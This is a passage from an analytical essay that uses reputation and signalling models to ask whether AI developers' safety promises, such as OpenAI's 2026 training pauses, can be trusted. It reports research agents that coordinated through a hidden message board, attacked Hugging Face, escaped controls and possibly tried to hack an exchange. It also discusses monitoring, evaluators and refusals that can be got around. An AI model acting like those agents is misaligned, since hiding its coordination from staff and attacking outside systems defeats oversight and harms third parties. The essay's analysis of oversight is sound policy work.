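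The loss was probably moderate. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). So it gave up perhaps one or two months of extra sales from an improved model.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave few figures. It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run it.

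The 20% overhead applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. If the company monitored half of its inference, for example, the total cost of inference would rise by 10%. The overhead is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic reported for its early classifiers, and it may fall, as Anthropic's did, with better technology. Monitoring is also a continuing expense, so an opportunist could reduce it once public attention had moved on, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

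The time lost probably mattered more. The two weeks in the summer and the 11 days in September total 25 days, about a third of the time between OpenAI's discovery of the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and the end of the second pause. If American developers are about three months apart, as Amodei's argument about Anthropic's delay suggests, 25 days is more than a quarter of a typical lead. The largest run was on hold for longer than two weeks.

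OpenAI also could not count on its main rival to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said only days before that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. However, OpenAI lost less than 25 days of progress because it continued smaller-scale training in the summer and kept developing products.

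### Why an opportunist might also have paused

In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) calls the summer pause the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns. But both pauses came after breaches, which give even an opportunistic firm a reason to stop.

Suppose a public breach would cost a developer 200 in lost customers, lawsuits and stricter laws. A pause costs 30 and halves the chance of a breach. Before the first breach, the developer puts that chance at 10%, so a pause would save it only 10 on average, and it doesn't pause. After the breach, it raises its estimate to 40%. A pause would now save it 40 on average, so it pauses, even though its aims haven't changed.

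Another developer might also care about the harm to other people and count it as a further 500. At a 10% risk, a pause saves this developer 35 on average, which is more than it loses by pausing, so it pauses before anything has gone wrong. The period before the first public breach is therefore the most revealing, because a more careful developer would have paused then and a selfish one would have carried on.

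OpenAI's record from that period is not good. Its agents had worked together for months before the attack on Hugging Face, leaving one another notes on a message board unknown to staff. The company said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards already on its released products would have prevented the attack. A committed developer that underestimated its research models might have made the same mistake, but OpenAI did not need new technology to avoid it.

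OpenAI gives a different account of its motives. It told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had made the work more urgent. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if models' abilities were advancing faster than safety work. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted companies and countries to develop ways to coordinate such slowdowns. In November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on capabilities.

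Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. She argued that developers should take enough time to meet a reasonable standard, rather than delay for a fixed period. OpenAI's September pause fits this advice better than its first one, because in September the company promised to resume only after closing the gap and retesting its defences.

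Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Several senior safety staff had already left, and he added that even more researchers would leave without a pause. An opportunistic firm that depended on those researchers would also want to keep them. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment to determine how long such efforts last.

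OpenAI had other selfish reasons to look careful. It was preparing to go public, and the American government was developing a process for evaluating models before release. The company also faced questions about its safety staff. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

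OpenAI's disclosure of the September escape is somewhat more informative than the pause that followed. A few questions sent to a public chatbot might never have attracted attention, yet OpenAI published a technical report within five days and admitted a gap in its controls. But it may have feared that others would find out. Kahn reports that in the same week Transluce AI, an independent research firm, announced evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

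This suggests that observers should become only slightly more confident in OpenAI. If 95% of committed developers and 75% of opportunists would pause after a serious public breach, an outsider who had thought the two types equally likely would be 56% sure, after seeing one pause, that the developer was committed. Counting the two pauses and the shelved model as three independent acts would raise that to 67%. But OpenAI did all three within about ten weeks and under much the same pressure, so 56% is the better estimate. A pause by OpenAI without a recent breach, like the one Anthropic says it made in November, would be stronger evidence.

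## Where AI developers fit these models, and what can stand in for a clean record

AI developers share some features with each player in the earlier models but don't fully match any of them. The table compares developers with those players on the points that matter most for predicting whether a player with a good record will keep its next promise.

| | Chain store | Informant | Partner | Borrower | Online seller | AI developer |
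|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest temptation, against the value of future trust | Larger only near the last town | One issue can outweigh all the others | The other side limits it by choosing the stakes | The lender limits it by choosing the loan | Grows with the orders a seller can take before the first complaint | Unknown, possibly larger than all future trust |
| Does the game end? | Yes, at a known town | Yes, after the last issue | Not at a fixed time | Yes, with the last loan | When the seller chooses to leave | Perhaps, if one developer gains a decisive lead |
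| Who can punish? | Later entrants | The receiver | The other partner | Lenders, if they recognise a defaulter | Buyers and the site | Staff, customers, investors and governments |
| What do others see? | Every response | Whether each report was true | Every betrayal | Defaults, but not the choice of project | Ratings, often after a delay | Reports and products, but little of what happens inside |
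| Is the player one mind? | Assumed, though Milgrom and Roberts doubt it | Usually | Assumed | Assumed | Usually | No |

In these models, the chain's rivals know what a town is worth, and a lender knows how much a borrower could take. Nobody knows the most an AI developer could gain by breaking a promise. It might be a few months of extra sales or a lasting advantage over every other company. Outsiders therefore can't work out how far to trust the developer, and its own managers may not know what they would do.

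A developer is also made up of many people who disagree. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) mentions reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

The enemy in Sobel's model can keep a plan to himself for years, but a company would have to share its plan with some employees. If ten employees had to know about a hidden breach, and each had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one did so would be about 65%. A long-planned deception is therefore less likely from an AI developer than from a single spy. The risk of exposure does much less to prevent an open change of policy. A developer's "type" depends partly on which employees win internal arguments, and it can change when the losers resign.

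### Would a decisive lead end the game?

Buyers can't rely on reputation to keep a firm honest in its last year, because the firm has no later sales to lose. An AI developer might have as little to lose even while still growing, if its models became so much better than everyone else's that no customer, rival or government could hurt it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem among states. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their worst case is a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a country get its way using any form of power and stay in that position indefinitely.

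They describe two obstacles to a believable promise. In the *power shift* problem, a country's conduct today is poor evidence of what it would do with far more power, and a penalty that looks large now might seem trivial once it has that power. In the *type shift* problem, the country's aims change, because new leaders take over or the same leaders want more once they can have it.

Even a small chance of a decisive lead could change a developer's decision. Suppose its reputation is worth 90, and skipping a promised pause would bring it 20 in earlier sales. It would normally pause. But suppose skipping the pause also gives it a 7% chance of a lead worth 1,000, after which a bad reputation could not hurt it. It now expects to gain 90 (20 plus 7% of 1,000) and lose about 84 (93% of 90), so it skips the pause.

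A firm also has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects another company to take a decisive lead. In the first section's example, a firm that earned 10 a year from trust and valued next year's money at 0.9 of this year's would keep a promise unless breaking it gained more than 90. If the firm sees a 30% chance each year that another company will take a decisive lead and make its reputation worthless, that limit drops to 17. Reputation could therefore stop restraining developers well before any of them is dominant.

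Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible even for a state, which would have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation. It would be harder still for a company, which operates under a government with courts and police. But the calculation above depends on what the developer's leaders believe, and they could act on a mistaken belief.

A better reply is that many people can punish a developer before it gets that far. Staff can leave or refuse to join. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few people, though he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence. There is other evidence that staff have some power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being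 responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause with OpenAI's employees in September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

Customers and investors have less consistent interests. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that a developer that slows down too much risks losing customers to a rival with a more capable model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI. Many investors might therefore punish a long pause more than a broken promise to pause.

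Governments can stop a company altogether. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the American government can already block models in practice, and that it did so with Anthropic's Fable 5 in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". A developer that expects arbitrary treatment has less reason to behave well, because good conduct may not protect it.

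So the game has not ended, but some of the players who could punish a developer today would reward it for carrying on.

Developers also release models in a series of steps and need new money, staff and computing power for each one, which gives outsiders repeated chances to respond. But in the importer example, an opportunistic supplier waits to cheat if the next order is sufficiently larger than the current one. If each generation of models is worth far more than the last, an opportunistic developer will likewise keep its promises through the early generations and break one at the last step where anybody could have stopped it. Some of the most important steps may also happen inside the company, where a new model can speed up research for months before the public hears of it.

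Patell and Guest's analysis also weakens some of the evidence from costly acts. In Spence's model, a signal works when the good type gives up less to send it than the bad type does. But a country that plans to exploit a decisive advantage gains more from being left alone until it has one than a country with no such plan, so it will give up at least as much to look harmless. Similarly, an opportunistic developer that expected a lead worth 1,000 would willingly spend 100 on safety research to keep regulators away.

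A developer that plans to break a large promise would find a delay harder to copy than a financial loss, because it needs to stay ahead to win the prize. Lost time is therefore better evidence than an equal loss of money that a developer will keep its promises, unless the developer is so far ahead that it can spare the time.

### Developers that will pause only if their rivals do

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios, they acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". A developer that abandons a pause may therefore be a conditional cooperator, willing to pause if its rivals do. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one developer.

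| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Either type pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator carries on | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunist carries on | 4 | 1 |

When the rival carries on, both types do better by carrying on too, so an outsider who sees a developer abandon its pause then learns nothing about its type. The two types behave differently only when the rival pauses. In that case the conditional cooperator prefers to pause, while the opportunist carries on to get ahead.

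With these payoffs, the conditional cooperator also has to believe that its rival is more likely than not to pause. If it puts the chance at 40%, it expects 1.2 from pausing and 1.4 from carrying on, so it carries on as an opportunist would, despite its better intentions.

The most informative test would be a pause by rivals that the developer could verify. A conditional cooperator would match it, while an opportunist would find a reason not to, such as a smaller competitor that had not joined. Until then, outsiders can check whether the developer says exactly what its rivals would have to do for it to pause, and whether it accepts inspections that would expose its own breaches as well as theirs. They can also check whether it takes precautions that would barely weaken its competitive position, such as reporting accidents promptly, since a rival's behaviour is a poor excuse for neglecting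 these.

The events of 2026 did not provide a clean test. OpenAI slowed down in August even though Meta did not. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Nolan writes that some people in the industry credited the petition. But each company had just had trouble with its own AI agents, and fear of another incident explains the two pauses at least as well as cooperation does.

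The companies also had no way to coordinate. Altman presented three proposals for slowing down to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will struggle to get every leading developer to agree on one. On 29 September the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A conditional cooperator needs such pacing most, because it can't respond to a pause it can't see.

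A company's requests to lawmakers are another kind of evidence. A developer that would pause if everyone else had to should want a law that makes everyone pause, while an opportunist should prefer a law that requires only what it already does.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and independent evaluators at all developers of the most advanced models. It also called for any federal law to override state laws only on the specific safety functions that law covers. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, and it took its definition of catastrophic risk from California law.

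Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, defended the draft after the leak. He said it left out some things the company wanted and the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and he promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that the bill was too weak to justify overriding state laws. He argued that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

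Six weeks later, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. His proposal fits conditional cooperation better than the draft bill did. But a company loses little by proposing a strict law that seems unlikely to pass. We would learn more from its lobbying if Congress were about to vote on such a law and a weaker alternative were available.

### Penalties set in advance

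On darknet markets, escrow and bonds protected buyers without requiring them to know a seller's type. The AI equivalent is a penalty that a developer accepts before it is tempted to break a promise. The importer's supplier could gain 240 by stealing one large order and would lose future profits worth 180. It would have delivered the order if it had also stood to lose a deposit of more than 60. The deposit would have protected the importer even if it could not tell whether the supplier was committed or an opportunist.

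Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put resources into escrow and forfeit them if it broke a promise of restraint. They see three difficulties:

- If the country gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break the promise.
- A deposit that seems huge today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer.
- A sufficiently powerful country could take the deposit back by force.

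One proposed solution is to keep AI chips in another country indefinitely. The United States could still use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

Escrow is more practical for AI companies than for states because a company couldn't easily take its deposit back by force. A company that rents its computing power could also agree to let the owner cut it off after a breach. The penalty is hard to size, though. A company that expects a decisive lead would ignore a deposit that could bankrupt it in ordinary times, and a deposit large enough to deter it might be more than any honest company could afford. Somebody also has to decide whether the company broke its promise, and a vague promise would give the deposit's holder little to enforce.

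### Evaluators inside the company

German intelligence had few independent ways to check Garbo's reports. Outsiders are in a similar position when a developer describes its own safeguards. Amodei proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they can judge whether the safeguards are adequate and work as described. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily, and the White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

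Evaluators increase a developer's expected loss from breaking a promise by making the breach easier to discover. If a developer would lose trust worth 90 when outsiders discovered a breach, and the chance of discovery was 10%, its expected loss would be only 9. If embedded evaluators raised that chance to 80%, the expected loss would be 72. The developer would then keep promises eight times as burdensome, even with the same managers and aims.

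This protection depends on who appoints the evaluators and what they may publish. Mowshowitz warns that under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Random assignment and licensing by a government agency would reduce this incentive. An evaluator who works beside the staff every day may also come to share their views. Regular rotation would help with that, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

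Evaluators would also have to look for models that the company had not shown them. Patell and Guest point out that a country checking compliance with an AI agreement must confirm both that the known models are safe and that there are no secret ones. A company's records of how its chips were used would help, because a large training run is hard to hide from someone who can account for all the computing power.

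### Thresholds that cost something each time

The importer learned about its suppliers by gradually increasing its orders, but this worked only when each order tempted an opportunist to cheat. Limits on AI capabilities could work similarly if a developer had to give something up at each limit.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

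OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a requirement to prove that safeguards work could stop a developer for a long time. But a developer that judges its own proof can pass every threshold without delay. Like a seller's 200 good ratings for phone cables, its record would then give little evidence that it would keep a larger promise.

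Developers could also manipulate the company's suggested measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks instead of accurate prediction.

Amodei's proposed waiting period has a more definite drawback. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

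A company would have to wait again with each new generation of models, so people would learn more from years of voluntary compliance than from a single six-week delay. If the law required the wait, compliance would make everyone safer, but people would learn much less from it about a developer's type. The rule would also need evaluators to enforce it, because outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using.

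### Law in place of promises

Klein and Leffler's buyers pay a premium for quality because no court will enforce the seller's promise. A law could do part of that work for AI, and it would also address the conditional cooperator's problem by binding its rivals. As Amodei puts it, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He suggests five principles:

| Principle | What it would require | An objection |
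|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | The company assesses itself |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Tests may miss how a model behaves in real use |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to check safeguards | Evaluators may depend on the company |
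| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model helps to build later ones | The proposed wait is short |
| Pacing the frontier | Control of the pace at which companies build more capable models | Officials may misjudge which models are safe enough |

Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, but he expects its decisions to be contested because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would prefer to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether safeguards are adequate, so an opportunist would have less room to argue.

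David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million would spend all of it.

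A law could exempt small developers, and Amodei's proposals target frontier models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and modify. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between exempting some dangerous models and burdening some harmless companies.

The charge fits some of the five principles better than others. Mandatory assessments and audits have large fixed costs, which help established companies. The waiting period would mainly slow whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up. A developer that lobbied hard for the audits and quietly gave up on the waiting period would look much more like an opportunist than one that did the reverse.

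An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it may still be good to start in the United States. But the many years of slower development that Lifland wants would far outlast the American lead over China. Until there is an international agreement, a developer could continue to argue that it can't slow down because its foreign rivals won't.

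### Making a breach impossible

All of these protections change what a developer gains or loses by breaking a promise, but if a decisive lead were valuable enough, no penalty would deter a developer from breaking its promise. Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would leave a country unable to do what it had promised not to do. The country might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

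A company's version might require an outside evaluator to approve a very large training job before the company's chips could run it. This would resemble the Bitcoin payments that need two of three keys, and it would work even if the developer turned out to be an opportunist. But this hardware might take several years to develop, and a developer could evade it by using other chips.

Guarantees that rely on a model's refusals are weaker still. Users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply retrain it to comply. A model might also help build a successor that doesn't refuse. To prevent this, each model would have to ensure that its successor had the same rule about what to refuse. But a developer also needs to be able to change a model whose aims turn out to be wrong, and it couldn't correct a badly written rule if its models protected that rule too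 well.
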